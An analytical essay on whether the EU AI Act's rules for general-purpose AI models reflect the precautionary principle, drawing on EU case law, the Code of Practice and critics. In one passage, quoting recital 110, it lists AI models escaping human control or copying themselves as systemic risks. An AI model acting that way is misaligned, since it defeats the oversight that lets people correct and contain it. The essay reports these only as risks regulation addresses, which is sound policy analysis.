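# The EU AI Act and the precautionary principle in European law

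## What the precautionary principle requires in EU law

The precautionary principle in European Union law allows public authorities to take protective measures while the existence or extent of a risk is still scientifically uncertain. It began in environmental policy, and EU institutions and national governments have since relied on it for food, medicines, pesticides and the Covid-19 pandemic. In 2024 the Union adopted the AI Act, a regulation on artificial intelligence with special rules for general-purpose AI models, such as the large language models behind chatbots. Whether the Act applies the precautionary principle, and whether the amendments of June 2026 weakened any precaution it contained, depends on what the principle requires. The EU treaties leave that almost entirely to the courts and the European Commission.

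### From environmental policy to a general principle

The EU treaties explicitly mention the precautionary principle only in Article 191(2) of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union (TFEU), which requires EU environmental policy to aim at a high level of protection and to rest on the principle, alongside others such as preventive action and "the polluter should pay". The treaty does not define the principle. The Maastricht Treaty of 1992 introduced it, and in the same year governments agreed in the Rio Declaration that "lack of full scientific certainty" was no reason to postpone cost-effective measures against serious or irreversible environmental damage. Ferri recounts in *The 'Antechamber' of Emergencies* (2025) that judges have since developed most of the principle's content.

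The European Court of Justice began to extend the principle to human health in *United Kingdom v Commission* (1998), a case about mad cow disease (BSE). On 20 March 1996 the British government's scientific advisers reported ten cases of a variant of Creutzfeldt-Jakob disease, a fatal brain disease, in people under 42. They had no direct evidence of a link with BSE but thought exposure to it was the most likely explanation. Two days later the EU's veterinary committee concluded that the available data could not prove transmission to humans, and recommended steps such as deboning the carcasses of older cattle. The Commission went further and on 27 March banned all exports of British cattle, beef and derived products, both to other member states and to the rest of the world.

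The United Kingdom objected that its existing controls had made any risk to people negligible. The Court upheld the ban, holding that when a risk to human health is uncertain, the institutions may act before its "reality and seriousness" are fully established. The judges drew support from the treaty's environmental provisions but, as Ferri points out, never used the words "precautionary principle".

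In *Artegodan* (2002), a dispute over the withdrawal of medicines from the market, the Court of First Instance (the lower EU court, now called the General Court) reasoned that the treaties require a high level of protection for health, consumers and the environment in all EU policies. It concluded that the precautionary principle "can be defined as a general principle of Community law". Paulini (2020), in *Fact or Fiction?*, treats this passage as the decisive step in extending the principle beyond environmental policy.

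How far the principle extends is less clear. In the *Blaise* case, the European Court of Justice's *Judgment of the Court (Grand Chamber)* (2019) confirmed that it covers internal market measures that protect human health. In *Nordic Info* (2023), a case about Belgium's pandemic travel bans, the same court allowed the principle to justify limits on the free movement of people for the first time, but the aim was still to protect health. None of these cases concerned harms such as discrimination or damage to democratic debate. This leaves some doubt about how far the principle applies to the AI Act, an internal market law that also aims to protect fundamental rights.

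### Permission, duty and proof of safety

Under the formula from the BSE case, the institutions "may" act. This is the weak version of the principle, which permits action without requiring it. Paulini collects stronger language from other judgments. In *Pfizer v Council* (2002), the Court of First Instance wrote that an authority "can be required to act even before any adverse effects have become apparent". In *French Republic v Commission*, it described an institution as "bound" to adopt provisional measures once a risk exceeds the level that society deems acceptable. That duty is limited because political authorities decide what level is acceptable.

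*The Precautionary Principle under European Union Law* (Donati, 2021) reconciles the two lines of cases by separating procedure from substance. Authorities must take the principle into account by examining the expert assessment carefully and impartially, considering the pros and cons of acting, and giving reasons. They are then free to adopt a measure or to decline. The European Commission's *Communication from the Commission on the precautionary principle* (2000), the main official guidance on the subject, supports this reading, stating that the "decision to do nothing may be a response in its own right."

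The strong version of the precautionary principle bars an activity until its promoter proves it safe. EU legislators have taken this approach for certain products, including medicines, pesticides and food additives, which companies may sell only after approval. The European Commission called prior approval one way of applying the principle and refused to make it a general rule. A law can therefore be precautionary in the EU sense even if it lets products onto the market without prior proof of safety.

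### Prevention, proportionality and the risk-based approach

Prevention concerns risks that science has established. A limit on discharges of a solvent is preventive if chemists know that the solvent poisons rivers, and precautionary if their studies conflict. Donati also distinguishes uncertainty from ignorance, where no scientific information exists. Precaution requires at least some data. The courts use these terms loosely, and in *Pfizer* the judges called a ban adopted under uncertainty a "preventive measure".

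Proportionality requires an EU measure to be suitable for its aim and no more burdensome than necessary, whatever the state of the evidence. The precautionary principle concerns whether authorities may act on incomplete evidence at all. Judges increasingly examine the two together. Ferri cites *BASF Agro* (2018), in which the General Court described the duty to assess a precautionary measure's impact as "no more than a specific expression of the principle of proportionality". Examining the two together tends to help regulators, because courts accept a wider range of measures as necessary when a risk is uncertain. In *Pesce* (2016), the Court of Justice accepted an order that Italy remove all host plants, including healthy ones, within 100 metres of any plant infected with the bacterium *Xylella fastidiosa*, although the EU's food safety agency had found only a correlation between the bacterium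 and the rapid drying-out of olive trees, not proof that one caused the other.

The risk-based approach sets the strictness of rules by the probability and severity of harm. It needs an estimate of probability, and the precautionary principle exists for cases in which scientists cannot supply a reliable one. The two are compatible, because a regulator can sort products by estimated risk and still act early on those whose risk nobody can yet estimate. The Commission itself placed precaution within ordinary risk management. A risk-based law can therefore be precautionary, but is not necessarily so. Paulini contrasts the risk-based approach with the hazard-based approach of EU pesticide law, under which authorities normally refuse a substance that has a property such as carcinogenicity, even if the resulting risk would be low or manageable.

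### The six tests

The Commission issued its 2000 Communication after the EU lost a dispute at the World Trade Organization over its ban on hormone-treated beef. It wanted to explain when it would rely on precaution, and also to discourage governments from using the principle as disguised protectionism. The text is guidance and cannot alter the treaties. In it the European Commission set two preconditions for invoking the principle and listed six features that the resulting measures should have. Regrouped, and read with the case law, these give six tests:

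1. Authorities have identified a possible harm from a product, process or phenomenon.
2. A scientific evaluation, as complete as possible, leaves real uncertainty about the risk. The cause may be missing data, conflicting studies or a suspected but undemonstrated causal link. Regulators should give due weight to a minority scientific view if its holders are credible.
3. The measure is proportionate, non-discriminatory and consistent with similar measures. It must not aim at zero risk. Regulators should consider less restrictive options that give equivalent protection, though a total ban is sometimes the only possible response.
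4. Authorities have examined the benefits and costs of acting and of not acting, in the short and the long term. This includes an economic analysis where one is feasible, but public health carries more weight than economic considerations. Donati reads *BASF Agro* as making the examination legally binding.
5. Authorities review the measure as science develops. They may keep it for as long as the data remain inconclusive and the risk too high to impose on society, so its provisional character depends on the state of knowledge and not on a fixed date.
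6. The law may make the producer responsible for supplying the evidence, case by case.

Not all of these tests distinguish precautionary laws from other laws. The Commission noted that proportionality, consistency, cost-benefit analysis and review belong to good risk management in general, including where the science is complete. A law can therefore satisfy tests 3, 4 and 5 while dealing only with well-understood dangers. Showing that a law is precautionary requires evidence that legislators acted on a risk that meets test 2. Test 6 is optional, but legislators who have used it have moved some way towards the strong version.

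### *Pfizer*: a ban on incomplete evidence

The courts have treated these requirements most fully in *Pfizer v Council* (T-13/99). Farmers used virginiamycin, an antibiotic, as a feed additive to make livestock grow faster. The concern was that bacteria in the animals would become resistant, and that the resistance would pass to people and stop human medicines from working. In December 1998 the Council, made up of ministers from the member states, withdrew the authorisation for virginiamycin and several other antibiotics in feed. Pfizer Animal Health, the sole producer of virginiamycin, sued. It first asked the court to suspend the ban while the case ran. The court's president refused, ruling that economic interests could not outweigh the need to protect public health (European Court of Justice, *Press Release No 48/99*, 1999).

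Pfizer's case had scientific support, since the EU's scientific committee on animal nutrition had advised that the additive posed no "immediate risk" to public health. The company alleged errors in assessing and managing the risk, misapplication of the precautionary principle, inadequate reasons and a breach of its legitimate expectations. According to an abstract by the United Nations Environment Programme (UNEP), the court rejected every claim.

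The judges held that a risk assessment need not supply "conclusive scientific evidence of the reality of the risk", as quoted in the case note *Precautionary principle*. The assessment had to be as thorough as the circumstances allowed and draw on the best available data and the latest international research. If authorities had no time to complete one, they could still act where protection appeared essential, given the level of risk they had chosen as their threshold. The committee's advice did not bind the Council. Donati explains that an institution may depart from its experts' advice if it gives reasons and relies on another opinion of at least the same scientific level.

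The court also held that a measure could not rest on "a purely hypothetical approach to the risk, founded on mere conjecture" without scientific verification. No producer can prove that a product carries zero risk, so authorities could ban anything if a merely conceivable harm were enough. If the Council had only speculated, without supporting research, that resistance might spread from livestock to people, the ban would have lacked a lawful basis.

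This minimum may not be very demanding in practice. Ferri notes that the same court applied the principle in *Alpharma* and *Solvay Pharmaceutical* even though the institutions had not carried out a risk assessment before acting. Some scholars conclude from these cases that regulators could invoke precaution almost whenever scientists disagree.

### *Blaise*: a law under attack as too lax

In *Blaise* (C-616/17), the criminal court in Foix, France, asked the Court of Justice whether the EU pesticides regulation was too weak to comply with the precautionary principle. The court was trying 21 people who had entered shops in the department of Ariège on 27 September 2016 and damaged cans of weedkiller containing glyphosate. In their defence, they pleaded necessity and the precautionary principle. The Foix court suspected that companies could choose which ingredient to declare as active, that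 authorities overlooked the combined effect of several ingredients, that companies supplied their own safety studies with no independent counter-analysis, and that finished products were not tested for long-term toxicity.

The European Court of Justice agreed that the legislature had to comply with the precautionary principle, and added that mentioning the principle in the regulation did not prove compliance. Lawmakers had to create a framework that gave authorities enough information to assess the risks. Because lawmakers also had to balance several objectives and apply complex criteria, the Court looked only for "a manifest error of assessment", and found none. It considered the companies' burden of proof a point in favour of the regulation, because it ensured that nobody could presume a pesticide harmless. The Court also interpreted the regulation as requiring authorities to consider evidence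 that contradicted a company's studies, and to reject an application if the proof was insufficient.

Paulini objects that the Court announced a standard and then did not apply it. On the definition of active substances, for example, the judges asked whether the criteria were clearly insufficient, although their own standard required them to ask whether the criteria were sufficient. They also examined the text of the regulation but not how authorities had applied it. Advocate General Sharpston, who advised the Court, had explained that the regulation did not expressly require long-term toxicity tests on finished products as a compromise that took account of cost and delay. The Court did not examine whether this compromise was a good one.

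The courts rejected both Pfizer's argument that regulators had been too strict and the French activists' argument that they had been too lax. Donati writes that a court can find a manifest error only if the defect is both apparent and severe. Judges check whether the decision is plausible on the evidence and whether the authorities followed the required procedure. This scrutiny can still be detailed. In *Pfizer*, the court examined the science so closely that critics accused it of acting as a "super-expert". National governments get less latitude, and the Netherlands lost a case in 2004 largely because its authorities lacked scientific data. An EU law's survival in court, however, is weak evidence that it is precautionary, and judges are unlikely to settle whether the AI Act meets the six tests.

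The principle has had more effect as a guide to interpretation. Under the same pesticides regulation, member states may authorise a product for up to 120 days in an emergency, and some had done so repeatedly. In *PAN Europe* (2023) the Court of Justice held that member states could not use this exception for substances that the Commission had expressly prohibited. Ferri attributes the ruling partly to the legislature's declaration in the regulation that the provisions rested on the precautionary principle.

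## Whether the rules for general-purpose AI models are precautionary

### The treaty basis and the Code of Practice

The AI Act's opening recitals contain no declaration of the kind that helped the judges in *PAN Europe*. The European Parliament and Council's *Artificial Intelligence Act* (2024) rests mainly on Article 114 TFEU, the power to harmonise national laws for the internal market. Article 16 TFEU, on personal data, supports only the Act's restrictions on certain uses of AI in law enforcement. The Act does not rest on the treaty's environmental provisions, where the precautionary principle appears. Recital 1 sets the aim of a "high level of protection" for health, safety and fundamental rights, without mentioning precaution. Vargas and De Gregorio write in *The Transformation of European Risk Regulation* (2026) that the Union's digital policies of the past decade do not formally invoke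 the principle.

The Act's omission of the precautionary principle does not settle whether these rules are precautionary. The Court of Justice upheld the ban on British beef on precautionary reasoning without naming the principle, and in *Artegodan* the lower court derived the principle from the same high level of protection that recital 1 of the Act sets as an aim. The omission matters more for interpretation, because a judge who wanted to read an exception in the Act narrowly on precautionary grounds would have no statement of the principle from the legislature to cite.

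The precautionary principle appears by name in the Code of Practice, a voluntary document drafted by independent experts and published in July 2025, which providers can use to show that they meet the Act's duties for general-purpose models. In recital (g) of the Safety and Security chapter, signatories recognise the "important role of the Precautionary Principle", particularly for systemic risks that nobody can yet assess fully because the data are missing or poor (Samwald, Bengio et al., *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models*). Under the same recital, signatories should therefore extrapolate from current adoption rates and research trends when they identify risks, and so consider abilities that models do not yet have.

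A recital in a voluntary code has little legal weight. *Catastrophic Liability* (2025) describes even the Act's own recitals as "nonbinding but clarifying", and companies may decline to sign the Code. Its drafters also state that adherence is not conclusive evidence of compliance with the Act. Recital (g) can still guide interpretation, so the AI Office could cite it against a signatory that treated missing data as a sign of safety. The European Commission's page *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* lists 21 companies that have signed the whole Code, including Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI. xAI signed only the Safety and Security chapter, and Meta is not on the list. Recital (g) does not apply to providers that do not sign, but they must show the Commission another adequate way of complying.

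### What the Act requires of providers

Article 53, which Eduverse's *General-purpose AI models* reproduces in its July 2026 version, applies to every provider of a general-purpose model. Providers must keep technical documentation for the authorities, inform companies that build the model into their products, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training content. A provider can comply with all four duties without reducing any danger. Open-source models are exempt from the first two unless they carry systemic risk.

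The stricter rules concern systemic risk. Artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 55* quotes the definition in Article 3(65), which covers risks "specific to the high-impact capabilities" of general-purpose models. The risk must have a significant impact on the EU market, either through the models' reach or actual or reasonably foreseeable harm to public health, safety, security, fundamental rights or society. It must also be able to spread at scale through products built on the model. Capabilities are high-impact if they match or exceed those of the most advanced models.

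Under Article 51, a general-purpose AI model is classified as having systemic risk if tests show that it has high-impact capabilities, or if the Commission decides that its capabilities or impact are equivalent. The Act presumes high-impact capabilities once training has used more than 10^25 floating-point operations (basic arithmetic calculations). The provider must notify the Commission within two weeks after the model meets the high-impact condition or the provider learns that it will. Under Article 52, the provider may then argue that its model exceptionally presents no systemic risk. The Commission can also designate a model that the provider has not notified.

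Article 55 adds four duties for providers of general-purpose AI models with systemic risk. They must evaluate the model, including by attacking it to find weaknesses; assess and mitigate systemic risks at EU level; report serious incidents; and protect the model and its physical infrastructure against cyberattack.

The Commission can evaluate models itself. *Article 93*, as published by the European Commission, says it may ask a provider to comply with its duties, to mitigate a risk, or to restrict, withdraw or recall the model. The compliance site RiskTemplate (2026) puts the maximum fines at 3% of global annual turnover or €15 million.

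### A model above the threshold

A common estimate of the computation needed to train a language model is 6 × parameters × training tokens. Parameters are the adjustable numbers inside the model, and tokens are the words or pieces of words in the training text. For each parameter and token, the computer performs about six operations, two to process the text and four to work out how the parameter should change.

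A model with 400 billion parameters trained on 15 trillion tokens therefore needs 6 × (4 × 10^11) × (1.5 × 10^13) = 3.6 × 10^25 operations, more than three times the threshold. A model with 70 billion parameters trained on the same number of tokens needs 6.3 × 10^24, or 63% of the threshold. With 15 trillion tokens, a model reaches the threshold at about 111 billion parameters. Carey (2025) notes in *Regulating Uncertainty* that the total also includes fine-tuning and the generation of synthetic training data, so a provider close to the threshold cannot count only the main training run.

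The provider of the smaller model has only the Article 53 duties, unless tests reveal high-impact capabilities or the Commission designates the model. The provider of the larger model can calculate before training begins that the model will cross the threshold, and the two-week notification period starts once it knows this.

If this provider has signed the Code, it must confirm a safety and security framework within four weeks of notifying the Commission and at least two weeks before release, and give the AI Office an unredacted copy within five business days. The framework divides each main risk into measurable tiers of model capability, at least one of which the model has not reached. It describes the safeguards for each tier and estimates when the provider's future models will pass the highest tier reached so far.

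Before release, the provider carries out a full risk assessment. The provider identifies the systemic risks, develops scenarios for them, tests the model and estimates the probability and severity of each harm. The tests may include human uplift studies, which measure how much better people perform a task with the model's help. The provider then decides whether the risks are acceptable, leaving a safety margin for errors such as tests that failed to bring out the model's full abilities.

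If the risks are unacceptable, the provider may not proceed as planned and must withhold the model or restrict access as necessary, add safeguards such as output filters, and repeat the assessment. If the risks are acceptable, the provider sends the AI Office a report that justifies the decision and describes foreseeable conditions that would invalidate the justification. It can then release the model without waiting for approval.

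The provider of a general-purpose AI model decides for itself whether to put the model on the market, while a pesticide company must wait for the authorities to approve its product. The rules for general-purpose models therefore do not follow the strong version of the precautionary principle. They may still follow the weaker version, which EU courts apply using the six tests.

### Harm and uncertainty

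Legislators identified possible harms in *Recital 110* (artificialintelligenceact.eu), including major accidents, disruption of critical sectors and serious consequences for public health. The recital also describes how a model could cause such harms, for example by making chemical or biological weapons easier to develop, helping attackers exploit software vulnerabilities, escaping human control or copying itself. It also lists discrimination and disinformation, although the courts have mostly applied the precautionary principle to health and the environment. The legal category does not cover every model that could cause these harms. *The Case for ESM3 as a General-Purpose AI Model with Systemic Risk* (2026) argues that a biology model with possible uses in weapons development appears to fall outside it.

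Test 2 is whether a scientific evaluation leaves real uncertainty about the risk. The uncertainty here is real. Carey describes the literature on the possible harms of these models as unclear, and suggests that the science may not be advanced enough to give satisfactory answers. Samwald and colleagues make a similar assumption in the Code, which requires the safety margin to allow for abilities that improve after the assessment, the past accuracy of similar assessments, and safeguards that users get around.

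Some safeguards may make the risk harder to measure. Signatories must report the limitations of their safeguards, for example that training a model on samples of bad behaviour may make later cases harder to detect.

Carey's article and the Code both date from 2025, the year after the Act's adoption, so they cannot show that legislators evaluated the science beforehand, and there is little evidence that legislators did so. Carey recounts that negotiators added systemic risk to the text late in the negotiations. They turned to general-purpose models only after the release of ChatGPT, which came almost two years after the Commission's proposal. Recital 110 refers to risks that "international approaches have so far identified" and cites no scientific assessment. *A False Confidence in the EU AI Act*, published by Tech Policy Press, objects that the link between a model's capabilities and systemic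 risk is "assumed rather than demonstrated".

Precaution can be justified even when a causal link has not been demonstrated. The 2000 Communication accepts an undemonstrated link as a form of uncertainty, and the Council relied on one when it banned virginiamycin. But the Council had research to support its ban, whereas the AI Act largely imposes duties first and requires providers to produce the detailed evaluation afterwards. The courts tolerated something similar in *Alpharma* and *Solvay Pharmaceutical*. The Act therefore satisfies the uncertainty part of the test, but less clearly satisfies the evaluation part.

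Carey regards systemic risk as a proxy for uncertainty about what these models might do, and criticises the Act for turning that uncertainty into a legal category with unclear limits. This may be a fault in a law that promises legal certainty, but it is also evidence that legislators acted because they did not know how large the risk was. The compute threshold likewise triggers duties without requiring anyone to estimate the probability of harm, and the presumption can take effect before anyone has tested the finished model.

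### Proportionality and the burden of proof

The rules largely meet test 3's requirements of proportionality and non-discrimination. Most providers of general-purpose models have only the transparency and copyright duties, while those with the most advanced models must also manage risks. The Code allows simpler compliance for smaller companies and aims to keep risk acceptable, not to eliminate it. The same threshold applies to European and foreign models.

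It is more doubtful whether the rules are consistent with how the EU treats other risks. A company needs approval before it may sell a food additive, but not before it releases a model that, according to the legislators' own list of risks, might help someone develop a biological weapon. One possible justification is that an approval system needs reliable tests. The Code acknowledges that finding the most effective safety methods "remains an evolving challenge". The lack of reliable tests would explain why the EU has not created an approval system, but it also means that providers are using the same unreliable tests to decide whether to release their models.

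The burden of proof, the subject of test 6, falls partly on the provider. Under Article 52, a provider that wants its model removed from the systemic-risk category despite the model's capabilities must show that it presents no such risk. *AI, Digital Platforms, and the New Systemic Risk* (2025) argues that some models should be removed, because a highly capable model with near-perfect safeguards may not be dangerous. If the evidence is inconclusive, the model stays in the category.

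Under recital (a) of the Code, signatories will also often need at least state-of-the-art measures to manage systemic risk, unless the risk can be "conclusively ruled out" by less advanced means. Few providers are likely to meet that condition while the risks remain so uncertain. But the condition concerns the choice of safety measures and does not keep a model off the market. Because it appears in a recital, it also has the same limited legal force as recital (g).

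Once a model is on the market, more of the burden falls on the Commission. It may request measures only where "necessary and appropriate", and it may request risk mitigation only after an evaluation has raised "serious and substantiated concern" of a systemic risk. The requirement for risk mitigation is close to the standard in *Pfizer*, where the authorities needed more than conjecture but did not need conclusive proof.

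### Has EU digital law left precaution behind?

Vargas and De Gregorio argue that EU digital law, including the AI Act, has moved away from the precautionary principle in three steps. The first was a change in who assesses risk. In older fields of regulation, scientific experts evaluated dangers and public authorities decided how to respond. Makers of medicines supplied data, but a public agency made the final decision. Under the EU's data protection and online platform laws, companies assess their own risks, because they hold the data and understand the systems. Authorities usually intervene only after harm or a breach.

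This largely describes general-purpose models, whose providers run the tests, set the criteria for acceptable risk and decide whether to release them. Carey adds that providers may narrow systemic risk to whatever they can measure technically, and notes that a draft of the Code moved risks to fundamental rights to a list for "potential consideration". Public bodies still have a larger role than Vargas and De Gregorio's account suggests. The Commission rules on disputed classifications and can evaluate a model itself, and a panel of independent scientists can alert it to risks. Under *Blaise*, a precautionary law may rely on companies' own studies if the authorities have enough information to assess the risk. The main difference from medicines and pesticides is that no authority has to reach a decision before a model is released.

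The second step concerns the kind of harm. Regulators can measure air pollution in micrograms per cubic metre and radiation in millisieverts, but they have no such unit for algorithmic bias or disinformation. Vargas and De Gregorio conclude that digital regulation relies less on science than on legal judgements about rights and democracy. This is convincing for some of the harms in recital 110, but less so for biological weapons or attacks on critical infrastructure, whose victims could be counted. Experts cannot measure how probable those harms are. Vargas and De Gregorio themselves explain that the precautionary principle arose for situations where quantitative risk assessment fails, including those where the outcomes are known but their probabilities are not. The gravest risks from general-purpose models are of this kind.

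In their third step, regulation moves from binding limits and bans to continuing assessment and mitigation. Article 55 follows the newer pattern and bans no model, but a measure can be precautionary without being a ban. Vargas and De Gregorio count environmental impact assessments as precautionary instruments, although these prescribe a procedure and not a result. Signatories of the Code must also withhold or restrict a model when necessary to keep its risks acceptable, and the Commission can seek its withdrawal. The weakness is that, before release, this protection depends on the provider's own judgement of what is acceptable.

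Amodio, in *A Post-Normal Science Framework for Rethinking EU AI Governance* (2025), similarly argues that environmental law treats uncertainty as a reason to act, whereas AI governance tends to treat it as a temporary problem that more data will solve. In Amodio's view, the Act's risk categories and technical standards assume that regulators can know and control the risks. The compute threshold is an exception, because it applies without such knowledge. Vargas and De Gregorio also recognise precautionary elements in the threshold and in the Act's list of prohibited practices. Crossing the threshold normally triggers the Article 55 duties, so the exception they make for it covers much of the regime for general-purpose models. Their argument is therefore stronger for data protection and online platforms than for these models.

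Teichmann (2025), in *Risk Reasonableness and Residual Harm Under the EU AI Act*, sees the Act as an attempt to reconcile precaution with proportionality. Teichmann finds precaution in the outright bans, such as the one on social scoring, and proportionality in the lighter duties for less dangerous uses. General-purpose models do not fit neatly into this scheme because the Act classifies them by capability rather than use. Both principles still apply to these models, but at different stages. A provider must assess and mitigate risks even when they are uncertain, while the Commission needs substantiated concern before it can ask for further mitigation.

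## Whether the Act regulates too much or too little

Some critics of the AI Act see a law that burdens companies on thin evidence. Others see one that trusts companies to police themselves.

### Ebers: risk-based in name only

In *Truly Risk-Based Regulation of Artificial Intelligence*, Ebers (2024) supports a risk-based approach but argues that the Act does not follow one, because it includes no risk-benefit analysis, rests on little empirical evidence, and singles out general-purpose models by a compute threshold that tracks risk poorly. Ebers concludes that the Act over-regulates in some areas and under-regulates in others, though the Commission could repair much of this through guidelines and secondary legislation. In an earlier version of the paper, dated June 2024, Ebers acknowledges the support of CCIA Europe, a technology industry association, and states that the research was independent.

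Ebers discusses benefits using the example of medical devices. A device that runs on a neural network may be more accurate than a simpler one, but doctors can follow how the simpler one works. The EU's Medical Device Regulation lets the manufacturer argue that the greater accuracy outweighs the risk of opacity. The AI Act can apply to the same device, but it does not make clear whether the manufacturer can rely on the same argument.

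Article 7 does, however, require the Commission to consider how large and how likely the benefits of a use are before adding it to the list of high-risk systems. Ebers acknowledges this but objects that benefits are only one of many factors in Article 7, and argues that regulators should weigh them separately against the risks.

Test 4 likewise requires authorities to examine costs and benefits, and the Commission did so before it proposed the Act. The stated purpose of the European Commission's *Impact Assessment of the Regulation on Artificial intelligence* (2021) was to assess the case for action and the impact of different policy options. The summary sheet, *Impact assessment on a Regulatory Framework for Artificial Intelligence*, mentions societal benefits, economic growth and competitiveness before the risks. The Regulatory Scrutiny Board (2021), which checks the quality of the Commission's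 impact assessments, attached the draft's tables of costs and benefits to its opinion.

This answers the claim that nobody considered benefits, at least for the original proposal, but not for the rules on general-purpose models. The assessment dates from April 2021, before legislators added those rules, so it could not cover their costs or the harms they would prevent. If the examination is legally binding, as Donati reads *BASF Agro*, the general-purpose rules are harder to defend on this point than the rest of the Act.

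Ebers points out that the Commission itself admitted "robust and representative evidence" of harm from AI was scarce. The Commission relied heavily on public consultations that used closed questions and suggested answers. Parliament and Council then added further bans and high-risk uses with little or no justification. Grozdanovski and De Cooman (2023), in *Forget the Facts, Aim for the Rights!*, found that the Commission had disregarded the evidence it gathered on several important points, including whether to write one law for all sectors or a separate law for each.

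Grozdanovski and De Cooman also offer a partial defence. The 2021 proposal dealt with threats to human rights, which are harder to quantify than physical harm. That may explain the thin evidence behind the list of high-risk uses, but the explanation is less persuasive for biological weapons or cyberattacks. A precautionary measure can rest on scarce evidence, but *Pfizer* requires an assessment as thorough as the circumstances allow, so neglect of the available evidence is a valid objection.

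Ebers objects that the rules for general-purpose models do not concern risk as the Act defines it. Article 3 defines risk as the probability of a harm combined with its severity, whereas systemic risk refers to effects on the EU market or society as a whole, which nobody can quantify in the same way. The compute threshold does not solve this problem, because a model's danger also depends on its architecture, the quality of its training and the context of its use, and some models below the threshold outperform larger ones. Ebers also calls the threshold political, because France and Germany lobbied to keep two start-ups, Mistral and Aleph Alpha, below it.

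If the lobbying had that effect, it is evidence of too little regulation, since a higher threshold brings fewer models under the stricter duties. Precaution ordinarily applies when the probability of harm cannot be reliably estimated. The lack of a reliable estimate shows that the rules for general-purpose models are not purely risk-based, but it does not show that they are unjustified.

Ebers therefore mostly argues that the Act applies precaution badly. A supporter of the principle could also ask legislators to examine costs and benefits and to use the evidence they have. Ebers departs from the principle by asking for "sufficient empirical evidence" before the law classifies a system as high-risk, whereas precaution allows authorities to act on less. But Ebers accepts that regulators may need a different technique where they cannot quantify the harm.

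### The case against precaution itself

Other critics reject the precautionary principle itself. Castro and McLaughlin (2019) argued that precaution would hold back AI. ITIF (2021), a technology policy think tank in Washington, predicted that the Commission's draft would become "the world's most restrictive regulation" of AI tools.

*The Precautionary Principle, Safety Regulation, and AI* (2024), by Howell for the American Enterprise Institute, a free-market think tank, applies the argument to the finished Act. Its premises are that the Act's risk-management approach comes from the precautionary principle in Article 191 TFEU, that regulators developed this approach for older "big data" AI, and that large language models are a different kind of technology. It concludes that rules for specific applications would probably manage the risks of language models better than one general law.

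The claim that the Act descends from Article 191 is doubtful, because the Act is not based on that article and does not name the precautionary principle. Smuha and Yeung, in *The European Union's AI Act*, recount that in June 2019 the Commission's expert group on AI recommended "a precautionary principle-based approach" for applications that threaten substantial harm. The Commission ignored this recommendation in its White Paper of February 2020, the blueprint for the Act. Smuha and Yeung have inside knowledge of these events because Yeung was a member of the group and Smuha coordinated it until July 2019.

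AEI has a better case that language models differ from earlier AI, and legislators accepted this when they set separate duties for providers of general-purpose models. But rules for specific applications would leave a gap, because the ability to help someone design a weapon is not an application that any company registers or sells. A regulator who looked only at applications might never examine it.

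AEI also compares the Act with the regulation of medicines and says that high-risk AI must pass "a rigorous testing and approval process". Such a process would reflect the strong version of the principle, but most of the Act does not require one. Smuha and Yeung explain that nearly all providers of systems on the Act's list of high-risk uses, such as hiring or credit scoring, may assess their own compliance, sign a declaration and start selling. Some biometric systems need an outside assessment, and AI in products such as medical devices or lifts goes through the checks product law already required.

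Durodié (2024), in *How the EU strangles innovation*, goes further and wants the EU to abandon the principle entirely. The publisher, MCC Brussels, is a think tank set up by Mathias Corvinus Collegium, a Hungarian college that Viktor Orbán's government endowed with state assets. Durodié argues that no adjustment can fix the principle, because it permits "action without evidence", justifies any effort to avert even a small danger, and only ever makes rules stricter.

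EU law contradicts the first two of these claims. Under the 2000 Communication, authorities should not aim at zero risk, and *Pfizer* rules out measures based on conjecture. Durodié's main example, glyphosate, also fits poorly with the claim that precaution works in one direction. In November 2023 the Commission renewed the herbicide's approval for ten years, and in June 2024 it rejected a request from environmental groups to reverse the decision. Durodié even quotes the Advocate General in *Blaise* saying that regulators should balance protection and agricultural productivity.

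Durodié is more convincing on review (test 5), and cites research finding that the EU courts have not seriously enforced it. This point could apply to any precautionary law, including the AI Act, although Durodié's examples come mostly from food, farming and chemicals.

### Carey: a category without clear limits

Carey criticises the general-purpose rules from the other side but still considers regulation essential. Carey reads systemic risk as a proxy for uncertainty and argues that the concept has no clear limits, so the companies that build the models largely decide what it covers. The paper also argues that the duties miss risks that take shape only in finished systems, because they attach to models. Carey concludes that the concept creates more uncertainty than it resolves.

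The Act's circular drafting is part of the difficulty. It measures high-impact capabilities against the most advanced models, so the standard moves whenever a company releases a better one. Carey compares this with EU rules on the mesh size of fishing nets, an example of how law that adopts a scientific view at one moment can end up enforcing a mistake. The rules were meant to preserve stocks by letting small fish escape, but experts later questioned the science because catching the largest fish removed those most likely to produce large offspring.

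A changing standard is a burden for companies, but under the precautionary principle the law should follow the science, and test 5 requires this. The Commission can amend the compute threshold and the criteria for designating models without a new act of Parliament and the Council. Carey replies that such revisions are always based on models that already exist, and so come late.

The claim that companies define the risk needs some qualification, because Carey was writing about the third draft of the Code of Practice. The final version treats chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks as central systemic risks that signatories must assess. A provider that signs therefore cannot leave out biological weapons on the grounds that they are hard to measure. The provider still decides how probable the harm is and how much of it to accept, which is arguably a more important power than choosing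 which risks to assess.

Carey's point about finished systems is harder to answer. Suppose a company builds an office assistant on a model with systemic risk. Unless the assistant is used for something on the high-risk list, the company has at most some transparency duties, even if its product gives millions of people access to the model's dangerous abilities. The model's provider must assess systemic risks but may know little about how others will connect the model to tools and data. Carey considers extending duties to the companies that build such products, but notes that small firms could then face heavy compliance costs and that responsibility would be spread among many firms.

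### ESM3: a model that the rules appear not to reach

ESM3 is a family of AI models for designing proteins. A user supplies part of a protein's sequence, structure or function, and the model predicts the rest. Its developer, EvolutionaryScale, lets researchers download the smallest version, with 1.4 billion parameters, for free. Versions with 7 billion and 98 billion parameters are available only through an online service with safety filters.

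*The Case for ESM3 as a General-Purpose AI Model with Systemic Risk* compares ESM3's abilities with the seven steps of a biological attack, from forming the intention to releasing the agent. It concludes that access to ESM3 could make four steps easier: designing the agent, learning from tests, building the agent and turning it into a weapon. Article 55 would require the provider to assess and reduce this risk, for example by restricting access, but only if ESM3 first counts as a general-purpose model.

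The Act requires a general-purpose AI model to show "significant generality" but does not say whether performing a wide range of tasks within biology is enough. Recital 98 suggests that it might be, since it treats models with at least a billion parameters, trained on large amounts of data, as general. The Commission's 2025 guidelines suggest that it is not. Their indicative test is training compute above 10^23 operations together with the ability to generate language, or to turn text into images or video. They also list models of weather or physical systems as examples outside the category.

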